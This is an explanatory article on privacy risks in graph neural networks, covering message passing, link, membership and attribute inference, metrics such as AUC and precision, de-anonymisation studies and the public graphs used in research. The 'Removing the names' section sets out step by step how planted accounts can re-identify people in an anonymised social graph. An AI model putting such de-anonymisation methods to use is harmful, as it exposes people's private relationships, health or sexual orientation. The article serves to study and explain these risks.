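# Privacy risks of graph neural networks: what they reveal about people and their connections

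## How does information about a person's connections get into a graph neural network's answers?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for connected records, such as people and their friendships, papers and their citations, or bank accounts and the payments between them. It classifies a record using both that record and others connected to it, directly or indirectly. Companies use GNNs to recommend friends and videos and to detect abuse and fraud. Because a GNN computes its answer about one person partly from other people's data, the answer can reveal who knows whom, what a profile contains, or whether someone's record was in the training data.

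A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the connections between pairs of them, called links or edges. In a social network, the nodes are people. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a system for the Russian social network VK, where a link means that two users are mutual friends. Its graph has 194 million users and 28 billion links. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and a link means that one paper cites the other. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their model on Cora, a small citation network with 2,708 papers and 5,429 links.

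Each node usually has features, which are recorded facts about it. VK's model uses three per user: gender, age and number of friends. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, which describe the words it contains. A node may also have a label, the category that the model has to predict. Cora has seven possible labels, one for each research topic, and the model predicts the topic of papers whose labels it has not seen. In friend recommendation, the model instead scores pairs of people.

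Similar people have contact more often than dissimilar people do, a tendency called homophily, so the links between people are far from random. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of sociological studies and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and even acquaintance. Race and ethnicity made the sharpest divides, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In one national US survey from the 1980s, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that random choice would produce.

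For graphs with labels, the usual measure of homophily is the share of links that join two nodes with the same label. *DuConTE* (2026) gives 0.81 for Cora, 0.745 for CiteSeer (another citation graph) and 0.647 for a newer collection, ArXiv-2023. If Cora's seven topics were equally common and papers cited each other at random, the figure would be about 0.14. Homophily is a large part of why neighbours help with prediction. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) explains that where homophily is strong, even label propagation, a simple method that copies known labels along the links, works well. Homophily also complicates claims about privacy, because someone who knows two people's profiles can often guess fairly well whether they are friends without using any model.

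In VK's experiments, the recommender scored 0.524 with profile features alone, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.600 when the features were replaced with a trainable identifier for each user, which lets the model learn where each person sits in the graph, and 0.628 with both. Utushkin and colleagues conclude that the graph is more informative than the profile for this task. If anything, the comparison understates the difference, because the profile-only version still ran over the friendship graph and one of its three features was the number of friends.

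### Message passing

The links enter the calculation through a step called message passing. The name comes from chemistry, where *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) brought several existing models for molecules into one framework. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. In each round, or layer, the model gathers the lists of each node's neighbours and merges them with the node's own, for example by averaging. It then multiplies the result by a table of weights set during training and applies a simple nonlinear function. This produces the node's new list, and the next layer repeats the process with the new lists.

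Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the best-known version. Its rule for one layer is

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ )

- H⁽ˡ⁾ is a table with one row per node, holding the nodes' values after l layers. H⁽⁰⁾ is the table of features.
- Ã is A + I. A, the adjacency matrix, has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes have a link and a 0 where they do not. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Adding it makes each node count as its own neighbour.
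- D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each node, the sum of its row in Ã. In a graph with unweighted links that is its number of links plus one. The power −1/2 means one divided by the square root.
- W⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's table of weights, which training adjusts.
- σ is the nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone.

For a single node v, the rule divides the values of v and of each neighbour u by √(d_v · d_u), where d_v and d_u are the two nodes' entries in D̃, and adds the results. It then applies the weights and σ. A friend with thousands of friends therefore counts for less than a friend with three. The rule matters for privacy because every layer uses Ã, the full list of links, whatever the model learns in training.

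Two other designs are common in the privacy literature. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which draws a fixed-size random sample of each node's neighbours and learns how to summarise them. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Snapchat's friend recommender started with GraphSAGE and later moved to graph attention, according to *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). VK's friend recommender uses a newer form of graph attention.

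### Four people, two layers

A graph of four people shows how links affect each person's value. Ana and Ben are friends, and so are Ben and Cal. Dee has no links. Each person has one feature, a yes-or-no fact, which is 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else. In each layer, a person's new value is the average of their own value and their friends' values. Hamilton and colleagues give this averaging rule as a variant of the GCN that differs from the original only by a minor normalisation constant. The weights are all 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and σ changes nothing because no value is negative.

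| | Start | After one layer | After two layers | After two layers, without the Ana–Ben link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer Ana's value becomes (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and Ben's becomes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.333. Cal's only friend is Ben, whose value was still 0 when the layer began, so Cal stays at 0. In the second layer Cal's average takes in Ben's new value: (0.333 + 0)/2 = 0.167. That number came from Ana, whom Cal does not know. (The exact GCN weights change only Ben's values, to 0.408 and then 0.340. Cal still ends at 0.167.)

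The last column of the table repeats the calculation without the friendship between Ana and Ben. Cal's value falls to 0, although Cal's feature and only friendship have not changed. Keeping the friendship between Ana and Ben but setting Ana's feature to 0 has the same effect. So Cal's 0.167 depends on both a link between two other people and a fact in Ana's profile, and an observer who sees a 0 instead cannot tell which is missing.

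The trace of Ana in Cal's value comes from running the calculation over the links, since this example involved no training. In most of machine learning, researchers attribute leaks about the training data largely to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Overfitting can make leaks worse in a GNN too, but the trace of Ana would be there even without it.

A value travels one link per layer, so a model with two layers reaches only as far as friends of friends. On VK, that can still include tens of millions of people for a single user, because some users have tens of thousands of friends. To limit computation, the system samples 30 neighbours at each step, so at most 930 other people feed into one user's result, and whether a particular friend of a friend is among them is partly luck. Even so, Utushkin and colleagues note that a single new link can affect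 many users' representations. They periodically recompute the representations of a large group of active users instead of tracing these effects as they happen.

### What comes out, and who sees it

When the task is to predict a label, the last layer produces one score per label for each node. The softmax function then turns a node's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the node's prediction vector. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) calls them the node's posteriors, as do many later papers.

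Suppose that the label in the four-person graph is also a yes or no, and that the value after two layers is used as the probability of yes. Cal's prediction vector is then (0.167, 0.833) and Dee's is (0, 1). The more likely label is "no" for all four people, so an observer who gets only the labels can't tell them apart. If the observer also gets the probabilities, they can tell Cal from Dee. That difference comes entirely from Cal's connections.

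Most attacks assume black-box access, where the attacker can query the model and see its answers but not its parameters. An attacker can have this access without breaking in. In a hypothetical example from He et al., a social network hires another company to build a GNN that spots fake accounts, then sends that company some users' prediction vectors for debugging. This gives the contractor black-box access to a model that runs on the network's private friendship data. *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2023) considers a more restricted attacker, an ordinary user of a service who sees predictions only for accounts they control.

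The form of a query depends on how the developers trained the model. In the transductive setting, there is one fixed graph, and the model answers only about nodes in it. For example, Kipf and Welling trained a model on Cora using the labels of just 140 papers (20 per topic) but the features and links of all 2,708. Since the model already has the whole graph, a query can be as little as a node's ID. In the inductive setting, the model learns a rule that also works on new nodes or entire new graphs. Veličković and colleagues used 24 graphs of interacting proteins, training a model on 20 and testing it on two that were entirely absent from training.

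People join live services and make friends on them every day, so these services need models closer to the inductive kind, though some models have features of both kinds. VK's model, for example, can process a graph with new links, but its learned user identifiers help only with people who were in the graph at the last training run.

The setting also determines what it means for a person to be "in the training data". Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, points out that test nodes in a transductive model also influence what the model learns, because their features pass along the links during training. Khosla therefore studies the inductive setting, where a node was either in the training graph or not. An inductive model needs someone to supply links with each query, and Khosla shows that adding or withholding those links can change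 the answers considerably even when the model's parameters stay frozen. In the four-person graph, for example, a query about Cal returns 0 if it leaves out the friendship with Ben and 0.167 if it includes Ben and Ben's friends.

### How researchers score an attack

Suppose an attacker sees the four values after two layers and wants to know who is friends with whom. Averaging pulls linked nodes towards each other, so a small difference between two people's values is a hint that they are linked. He and colleagues start from the same intuition. Four people make six pairs, two of them linked:

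| Pair | Linked? | Difference after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben–Cal | yes | 0.111 |
| Ana–Ben | yes | 0.139 |
| Cal–Dee | no | 0.167 |
| Ana–Cal | no | 0.250 |
| Ben–Dee | no | 0.278 |
| Ana–Dee | no | 0.417 |

To make definite claims, the attacker needs a cut-off. If every pair with a difference below 0.2 counts as linked, the attacker claims that the top three pairs are linked and is right about two of them.

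- Precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are right, is 2/3.
- Recall, the share of the real links that the attacker finds, is 2/2, or 1. The true positive rate is another name for the same number.
- The false positive rate, the share of unlinked pairs that the attacker wrongly marks, is 1/4.

The figures depend on the cut-off. At 0.15 the attack makes no mistakes, but the attacker has no obvious way of knowing that 0.15 is the right choice. Many papers therefore report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the AUC is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the table, both linked pairs have smaller differences than all four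 unlinked pairs, so the AUC is 1.

The same count gives 0.69 on the values after one layer, with ties counting half, and exactly 0.5 on the raw features. In this graph, the features alone are useless for finding friends, so everything the attacker learns comes from the message passing. This result depends on how the example is set up. In a homophilous graph, the features alone would already score above 0.5, and the fair measure of what the model leaks is the improvement over that score.

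AUC does not depend on how rare the true cases are, whereas precision does, and this weakness of AUC matters a great deal for links. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with 20 cases and a classifier whose true positive rate is 0.6 and whose false positive rate is 0.4. Precision is 0.6 if ten of the cases are positive but drops to 0.33 if only five are, although both rates are unchanged.

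A graph's density is the share of all possible pairs that are linked, and it is very low in friendship and citation graphs. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.67 million pairs, of which 5,429, or 0.15%, are linked. Suppose an attack finds 90% of the links and wrongly marks 5% of the unlinked pairs. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, about 95% of the pairs it marks are really linked. Run over every pair in Cora, it finds some 4,900 real links but wrongly marks about 183,000 unlinked pairs, so under 3% of the pairs it marks are really linked. In VK's graph, where roughly one pair in a million is linked, only about one in tens of thousands of the marked pairs would be. The attack would be right much more often if the attacker already had a short list of likely friends, so the choice of pairs to test can affect an experiment's results as much as the attack itself.

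## Which private facts can leak, and who could extract them?

Links are only one of the things an attacker can go after. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) groups six known attacks under three headings: link, label and membership inference. Researchers also study leaks about whole groups and about the shape of the graph, which makes five kinds:

- The existence of a link. Song and colleagues describe a healthcare network in which patients have links to doctors, support groups and other patients. A link to a cancer specialist would tell an outsider roughly what is wrong with the patient. In a bank's graph, a link may be a payment. Researchers call an attempt to find out whether two given nodes are linked a link inference attack, or link stealing.
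- Presence in the training data. If a clinic trains a model only on people with HIV, anyone who can tell that a man's record was in the training data has learned his diagnosis. This is membership inference.
- A hidden feature or label. A user may give a company their age but keep it off their public profile. Recovering a hidden feature like this from the company's model is attribute inference.
- A property of a group. A lender's model might reveal that most customers in its training data had missed payments. That exposes no single customer, but the lender's competitors would like to know it.
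- The shape of part of the graph, such as how many links a person has. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, point out that this number can be highly sensitive in a network of sexual relationships, where it is the person's number of partners.

Sometimes the link itself is private. Add Health, a US study of adolescent health, published a graph, without names, of the sexual relationships among almost 1,000 students at one high school. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that when such a graph also gives each person's gender, a single link can reveal sexual orientation. Online friendships are less clearly private, since most social networks at the time made them public by default and few users changed the setting. Links can also be trade secrets, as in He et al.'s example of a graph of interacting molecules, where finding each link may take an expensive experiment.

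### What friends reveal

Because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), a link also exposes facts about the people at either end. *Gaydar* (Jernigan and Mistree, 2009) analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from MIT's network. The share of a user's friends who identified as gay men correlated strongly with the user's own sexual orientation, and the researchers built a classifier on this share. Gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to a summary by the statistics blog FlowingData. An attacker who obtained a man's list of friends could therefore estimate his sexual orientation even if he had left it off his profile.

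Private facts can also be inferred about people who never joined a social network. Science News reported in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that a researcher named Garcia predicted non-members' marital status and sexual orientation from what their friends on the network had shared. The predictions improved as more members shared information about themselves. Garcia cautioned that this does not show that platforms actually build such profiles. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) deduced a substantial share of the relationships between non-members from the known contacts between members and members' email contacts outside the network.

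Attackers can infer social ties even from data that doesn't explicitly record them. Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Data Betray Users*, did this with public Yelp reviews from Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Their method finds about half of the true ties at a false positive rate of 10%, and more than 60% at a rate of 20%. But if only one pair in a thousand were a real tie, then at the 10% rate only about one in 200 of the pairs it identified as ties would be correct. Some attackers can tolerate that many false positives. Leng and colleagues estimate the return on spear phishing, in which a fraudster impersonates someone the victim knows, at 109% for a campaign of 500 attempts and 1,098% for one of 10,000.

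### Removing the names

An operator might hope to solve the problem by replacing every name with a random number before handing over the graph. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, showed how an attacker could defeat this by preparing in advance:

1. Before the release, the attacker opens a few accounts and links them to each other in a random pattern.
2. The attacker links each target to a different combination of these accounts.
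3. After the release, the attacker searches the nameless graph for the pattern, checking how many links each account has as well as the links among them.
4. The combinations then identify the targets, and the attacker reads off which of them are linked to each other.

In a test on 4.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal, whose links were already public, seven planted accounts were enough to identify an average of 70 targets after user names were removed. Identifying 70 people reveals whether each of the 2,415 pairs among them is linked. In a passive version of the attack, which needs no fake accounts, about four friends who pool what they know of their own links can usually find themselves in the released graph and then identify some of the people around them.

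Narayanan and Shmatikov thought an operator could spot the planted accounts more easily than Backstrom and colleagues expected, because real users have little reason to link back to a stranger's fake account. In their copy of the LiveJournal graph, they found no naturally occurring group of seven accounts with both the required kind of pattern and no incoming links, so a planted group would stand out if nobody linked back to it.

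Their own attack uses a second network in which the attacker knows who people are, and it doesn't require planting anything. They took 3.3 million users of the photo site Flickr as the known network and 224,000 Twitter users as the nameless one, and started from 150 people they had already matched across the two. For each unmatched Flickr user, the algorithm counts how many of that user's contacts it has already matched to contacts of each Twitter candidate. It accepts a match when one candidate's count is far enough ahead of the rest, then uses that match to help find others.

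Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the results on about 27,000 people whose names or usernames matched on both sites. The algorithm identified 30.8% of them correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and made no match for 57%, with well-connected people counting for more in these figures. The researchers call this a 12% error rate, but an attacker would care more that about 28% of the claimed matches were wrong (12.1 out of 42.9). The result is still striking because less than 15% of these people's relationships overlapped between the two sites.

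Later work removed the need for the two sets of records to cover the same period. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, studied the calls and texts of 43,606 mobile phone subscribers. The attacker trained a GNN to turn a week of someone's communications into a profile, then looked for the closest profile in the anonymous data. The first guess was right 52% of the time when the week's records included the contacts' own calls and texts, and 15% of the time when they included only the person's direct communications. After 20 weeks, the fuller records still identified 24% of people. A random guess would be right about once in 43,606 attempts.

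All of these attackers held the graph itself, or large pieces of it, with only the names missing. Someone who queries a GNN sees much less, so these success rates do not apply to that case. The studies show that deleting names before giving a graph to a contractor is weak protection. They also suggest that an attacker who rebuilt part of a graph from a model's outputs might match names to its nodes.

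### What an attacker could have guessed anyway

Jernigan and Mistree needed no access to a GNN, and neither did Leng and colleagues. If an attacker can work out a friendship from public reviews, a model that points to the same friendship has added little. A fair test therefore compares two attackers with the same background knowledge, K, only one of whom can query the model:

leak = (best score with K and the model's answers) − (best score with K alone)

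By this test, a model leaks only what an attacker could not have inferred as well without it. The attacker without the model has to make a serious attempt. To infer links, that attacker could compare people's profiles or apply ordinary link prediction to the links they already know. He et al. compared their attacks with link prediction and report that the attacks did better. To infer a hidden label, the attacker can take a majority vote among the labels of the person's neighbours. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* includes this vote among its six attacks, but an attacker who already knows those labels can take the vote without querying the model. *Taipan* (2026) presents a more elaborate attack that infers several sensitive attributes from other graphs, also without querying a model.

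In the Cora citation network, an attacker who knows that two papers are linked, and knows the topic of one, can guess that the other has the same topic and be right for about 81% of links. If an attack on a model names the hidden topic with 80% accuracy, the model leaks nothing to this attacker, even though the leak would look serious compared with random guessing. The same attack could reveal a lot to someone who knows neither the links nor the neighbours' topics. The amount a model leaks therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, and researchers have to state this when they report an experiment.

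The test shows whether changing or withholding the model would have protected a person, but it does not measure harm. If an attacker infers a man's sexual orientation from who his friends are, the man is no better off because the attacker did it without a GNN.

### Where the attacker stands

Attackers also differ in what they can see and what they can change. Four positions come up in discussions of GNN privacy:

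| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a prediction service | Prediction vectors for many or all nodes | Nothing |
| Business partner who holds the features | Prediction vectors for everyone in its records | The features sent with each query |
| Ordinary user | Predictions for their own accounts | Their own profiles and links, and new accounts |
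| Participant in joint training | Often the model's parameters as well as its answers | Their share of the training data |

The contractor hired to find fake accounts in He and colleagues' hypothetical example is in the first position. Such outsiders are common. In 2009, Narayanan and Shmatikov listed advertisers, application developers and academic researchers among those who received social-network data, and not all of them kept it safe. A security hole in a Facebook application made by the company Slide exposed the birthdays, gender and relationship status of strangers. This was an ordinary software flaw and did not involve a GNN.

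The second position comes from a real company, an international internet firm described in *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021). The firm had two divisions, one holding records of users' behaviour and the other holding records of who interacts with whom. Privacy rules prevented the second division from copying its links to the first. Instead, the first would send over features and labels, the second would train a GNN on them together with its links, and the first would then query the finished model. Wu and colleagues used research datasets to test whether the model's answers would reveal the protected links. The example does not involve an actual theft at the firm.

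The first division also takes part in joint training by supplying features and labels, but it never sees the model's parameters. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates to its parameters while each keeps its own records, so every participant can usually inspect the parameters.

An ordinary user has the least access but is the hardest attacker to exclude, because any open service lets people join and make connections. In Song and colleagues' example, a clinic wants to know whether one of its patients also sees another provider. It invents a patient, books that patient an appointment with the other provider, and watches how the predictions change for the records it controls. The attack works only if the service shows users probabilities and updates them as the graph changes.

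### GNNs in use

Companies' own papers show that the graphs behind GNNs in commercial use hold facts people would want to keep private. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that LinkedIn uses for its feed, job recommendations, advertising and suggested contacts. The graph has up to a hundred billion nodes and several hundred billion links. Some links record job applications, which many people would not want their current employer to discover. *LinkSAGE* (2024) describes LinkedIn's job-matching graph, which has billions of nodes and links, and reports that people submit more than 85 million applications a week through the company's job service. Zhao and colleagues report that Snapchat, which has hundreds of millions of daily users, relied on its GNN software for more than 20 product launches in friend recommendation over two years.

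LinkedIn's design would probably make it hard for an attacker who is only a member of the site to extract private facts. The GNN summarises each node as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which LinkedIn feeds into separate ranking models. Members see the resulting posts and suggestions, which carry much less information than a prediction vector. Employees who work with the embeddings could extract private facts much more easily.

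LinkedIn also adds artificial links to the graph to improve recommendations for less active members. It connects nodes with few links to similar nodes that have many, and found that about 50 such connections per node worked best. An attacker who recovered one of these links would learn that the two nodes have similar content, but nothing about what the member had done.

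## Which graphs is the research done on, and what can they show?

LinkedIn, Snapchat and VK have good reason not to publish their graphs, because doing so would expose links that their users may want to hide. Researchers therefore test attacks mostly on a small set of public graphs. Six of the thirteen entries below contain no people.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Features | Labels | What a link means | Origin |
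|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,429 | 1,433 words | 7 topics | Citation | Search portal for computer-science papers |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 papers | 4,552 | 3,703 words | 6 topics | Citation | Search engine for computer-science papers |
| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 44,338 | 500 words | 3 topics | Citation | Medical papers on diabetes |
| Tape-Arxiv23 (subset) | 13,167 papers | 23,735 | Title or abstract | 40 subject areas | Citation | Papers on the preprint server arXiv |
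| Twitch (six graphs) | 1,912 to 9,498 streamers | About 31,000 in the smallest | 3,169 | 2 (explicit language or not) | Mutual friendship | Game-streaming site |
| Twitch Gamers | About 168,000 streamers | 6.79 million | 8 account facts | Any of several account facts | Mutual follow | Same site, April 2018 |
| LastFM Asia | 7,624 listeners | Roughly 29,000 | 7,842, mostly artists | 18 nationalities | Mutual follow | Music-streaming site |
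| Facebook friends | 4,039 people | 88,234 | 1,283 | None (191 social circles) | Friendship | Ten users' friend lists |
| Facebook pages | 22,470 pages | Roughly 200,000 | 4,714 | 4 kinds of page | The pages like each other | Verified pages |
| Pokec | 1.6 million people | 30.6 million | Profile entries | Varies by study | One-way friendship | Slovak social network |
| Instagram | 11,339 users | 144,010 | Profile text | 2 (commercial or not) | Follow | Photo-sharing network |
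| Reddit | 33,434 users | 198,448 | Text of posts | 2 (popular or not) | Reply | Discussion site |
| Flickr | About 89,000 images | About 900,000 | 500 | 7 kinds of image | Shared property, such as location | Photo-sharing site |

Many of the figures come from *Multi-Scale Attributed Node Embedding* by Rozemberczki, Allen and Sarkar (2019), who collected the six Twitch graphs and the graph of Facebook pages. They give densities instead of link counts, so the link counts for Twitch and LastFM are estimates. For example, the Portuguese Twitch graph has 1.83 million possible pairs and a density of 0.017, which gives about 31,000 links. The LastFM estimate is much rougher because its density has only one significant digit. The counts for CiteSeer, Tape-Arxiv23, Instagram and Reddit come from *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, and PubMed's link count comes from Kipf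 and Welling. The figures for Pokec and Flickr come from the standard public releases.

### One name, several graphs

A result "on Facebook" may come from a graph of people or a graph of pages. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) distinguishes two Facebook graphs. In one, the nodes are verified pages of politicians, government bodies, television shows and companies, so an attack on it can't reveal a friendship. The other combines the networks of ten people who filled in a survey and sorted their friends into social circles.

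The second does contain friendships, but everyone in a network is a friend of the person at its centre, so any two people are at most two links apart. A two-layer GNN can therefore pass some information about anyone in a network to anyone else in it. *Attributed Social Network Embedding* (2017) uses another kind of Facebook graph, of students at the University of Oklahoma and the University of North Carolina, with seven anonymised attributes such as gender, major and dormitory.

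Other dataset names are just as ambiguous. The Reddit graph in the table links users, but an older one from Hamilton and colleagues links posts that the same person has commented on. In GNN research, "Flickr" usually means the graph of images, which is unrelated to the network of Flickr users that Narayanan and Shmatikov matched with Twitter.

Even Cora and CiteSeer come in several versions. *Flexible Attributed Network Embedding* (2018) gives Cora 5,278 links instead of 5,429. The larger figure is probably the number of citations, and the smaller one is the number of linked pairs, with two papers that cite each other counted once. The same source gives CiteSeer 3,312 papers and 4,732 links, which is 15 fewer papers but more links than in the table. Merging repeated citations would explain the difference in links, and the 15 extra papers in the table's version seem to have no links. These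 differences are too small to change any conclusion about privacy.

The Twitch graphs are available with different user features, and the choice could change a study's conclusion. According to *Enhancing Node Representations for Real-World Complex Networks with Topological Augmentation* (2024), researchers can choose between 3,170 raw features (Rozemberczki and colleagues count 3,169) and a ready-made list of 128 numbers per user. The 128 numbers come from the embedding method that Rozemberczki and colleagues introduced along with the data. That method takes random walks along the links and learns from the features of the users on each walk, so its output already contains information about who is connected to whom. If an experiment uses these numbers as the "features", an attacker who has them knows something about the links before querying the model. A study of link leaks on Twitch should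 use the raw features, or at least say which version it used.

### Cora and Twitch in detail

Cora's papers are all about machine learning, and its seven topics include neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. Each feature is 1 if the paper contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. The average paper contains only about 18 of the 1,433 words, so even papers about similar things often have few words in common. Most GNN studies treat a citation as a link in both directions.

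The links between papers in Cora reveal a lot about their topics. Rozemberczki and colleagues tested DeepWalk, a method that uses only the links and not the words. It predicted the right topic for 83% of the test papers after training on the topics of the other 80% of papers. A GCN, which uses both the links and the words, reached 88%. To interpret a result on Cora in terms of privacy, one has to imagine each paper as a person, its words as a profile, its citations as friendships and its topic as a fact the person would like to hide.

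In the Twitch graphs, each node is a person who streams video games, and each link is a mutual friendship between two of them. The features record the games a person likes, their location and their streaming habits, and the model predicts whether they use explicit language on their channel. Wu and colleagues describe each of the six graphs as the users of one country, whereas *FairRARI* (2026) describes each as users who stream in one language. The graphs' labels, such as PTBR and ENGB, combine a language and a country.

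The six graphs have the same set of features but no users in common, so researchers can train a model on one and query it about another. Wu and colleagues trained on the Spanish graph and attacked the other five. This resembles a company applying a finished model to new customers, a situation that experiments on Cora often leave out.

Twitch labels are much harder to predict from friends than Cora topics are. On the Portuguese graph, the GCN was right for about 70% of users, even though there are only two possible labels. *Twitch Gamers* (Rozemberczki, 2021) examined a larger graph from the same site and found that people who streamed in English, German or French tended to connect with others who streamed in the same language, but found no notable pattern for explicit content. If each of the six smaller graphs covers one language, they lack the strongest known form of homophily on Twitch,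 because everyone in a graph shares the same language.

### Why citation graphs became the default

Citation graphs were already available when GNNs arrived. Kipf and Welling tested the GCN on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and later researchers used the same graphs to compare results. The graphs are free, small and fully labelled, and because their nodes are papers, researchers don't need to ask for consent. Privacy researchers also adopted them. Other groups can easily repeat an attack on a GCN trained on Cora, which is an advantage over an attack on a company's secret graph.

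In the first study of link inference against GNNs, He and colleagues warn that their attacks threaten "sensitive social relationships among users", but none of their eight datasets contains a social relationship. Three of them, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, are citation graphs. The other five are chemical. He and colleagues describe their nodes as molecules and their links as interactions between molecules, but in the standard releases these datasets are collections of many small graphs, whose nodes are atoms or parts of proteins. The experiments support the claim that a GNN's answers can reveal its links, but they don't measure how well an attacker could infer friendships.

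Newer work uses a wider range of graphs, but citation graphs still get most of the attention. The 2026 audit of GNNs that use language models includes Instagram and Reddit among its six main datasets, but the charts of attack results in the body of the paper cover only three citation graphs: Cora, CiteSeer and Tape-Arxiv23. Results for other graphs are in an appendix.

Attacks on citation graphs are easy to check because anyone can read a paper's reference list, but this also means the experiments involve no secret and can't show how exposure would harm anyone. Many of the social graphs have a similar problem. Rozemberczki collected Twitch Gamers through the site's public interface, starting from one user and following links outwards, then dropped one-way follows and users with missing information. This leaves out people who hide their connections or leave their profiles half empty. A privacy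 study should care about these people in particular, and they may connect with others differently from the people who remain.

People also have far more links than papers do. A paper in Cora has four on average, while a person has about 44 in the graph of Facebook friends, about 81 in Twitch Gamers and nearly 290 in VK's graph. A model that averages over neighbours gives one link among four much more weight than one among 290. Song and colleagues saw this effect in LastFM, where predictions for well-connected users changed less when another user's features changed. Tests of such models on Cora therefore probably overstate how exposed a typical friendship on a large network would be.

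Because these graphs are small, research on them misses practical difficulties. An attacker who wants to score every pair of nodes would have to score 559 million in the Reddit graph, about 150 times as many as in Cora. VK has about 19 quadrillion pairs, so an attacker there would have to choose targets in advance.

The tendency of linked papers to share a topic is harder to allow for, because it helps the attacker both with and without the model. On CiteSeer, He and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.878 using only the nodes' features, so most of the apparent leak there could come from the papers' text. In the 2026 audit, a GCN with simple text features predicted the right one of seven topics for 80.8% of Cora's papers, but the right one of two labels for only 63.7% of Instagram's nodes and 60.0% of Reddit's. Social graphs vary, however. On LastFM, DeepWalk predicted the right one of 18 nationalities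 for 77% of users, so their connections are a strong clue to where they are from.

### Does it matter what a link means?

Defenders of citation graphs can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a GCN does the same arithmetic on a citation as on a friendship. Wu and colleagues prove that the limit of one link per layer holds for a GCN on any graph, whether its nodes are papers, proteins or people. An attacker who can change one node's features and watch which predictions change should learn something about the links in any of these graphs.

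Results on social graphs support the reply for this kind of attack. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the links among the Twitch users they tested, and Song and colleagues' best attack did well on LastFM, Flickr and five of the Twitch graphs.

The reply is much weaker for attacks that only compare predictions. These worked well on citation graphs in He and colleagues' tests, but Wu and colleagues found almost no links with them on Twitch, and Song and colleagues also got poor results. The attacks rely on message passing making linked nodes' predictions similar enough to stand out, which depends on the features, the labels and how many other nodes have similar predictions.

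The number of labels can also limit what an attack reveals. He and colleagues got their best results with correlation distance, which measures whether the entries of two prediction vectors rise and fall together, and both later studies used the same measure to test this kind of attack. Twitch has only two labels, so if the model returns one probability per label, each vector has two entries. Leaving aside ties, the correlation is then 1 if the same entry is larger in both vectors and −1 if not, so it shows only whether two streamers have the same predicted label. A different distance measure could use more of the information in the probabilities.

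This can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues also got poor results on LastFM, which has 18 labels, and on Flickr, which has seven. Flickr's nodes are images, so a special property of friendships can't explain the failures either. The studies also differ in more than their graphs. The attacks by He and colleagues targeted transductive models, while those that failed on Twitch targeted inductive ones, and Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that are hard to tell apart. A fair comparison would run the same attack on the same kind of model, and choose pairs the same way, on both citation and friendship graphs.

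Results from He and colleagues suggest that the type of graph would still make some difference. In one of their attacks, the attacker uses a shadow dataset (a separate graph with known links) to learn what the predictions of linked nodes look like. Against CiteSeer, a citation graph, this attack had an AUC of 0.965 when trained on Cora, another citation graph, and 0.801 when trained on AIDS, one of the chemical datasets. Message passing leaves traces of links in both kinds of graph, but the traces differ enough that an attack trained on one kind works less well on the other. An attack trained only on citations might have similar trouble with friendships.

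## Can a model's predictions alone reveal that two people are linked?

The simplest link inference attack measures how different two people's prediction vectors are and guesses that the people are linked if the difference is small. It works because message passing tends to make linked people's predictions more alike. The attack scores very well on citation graphs, at least when the unlinked pairs in the test are chosen at random. It is harder to say how much of that success comes from the model and how much from linked nodes being similar anyway.

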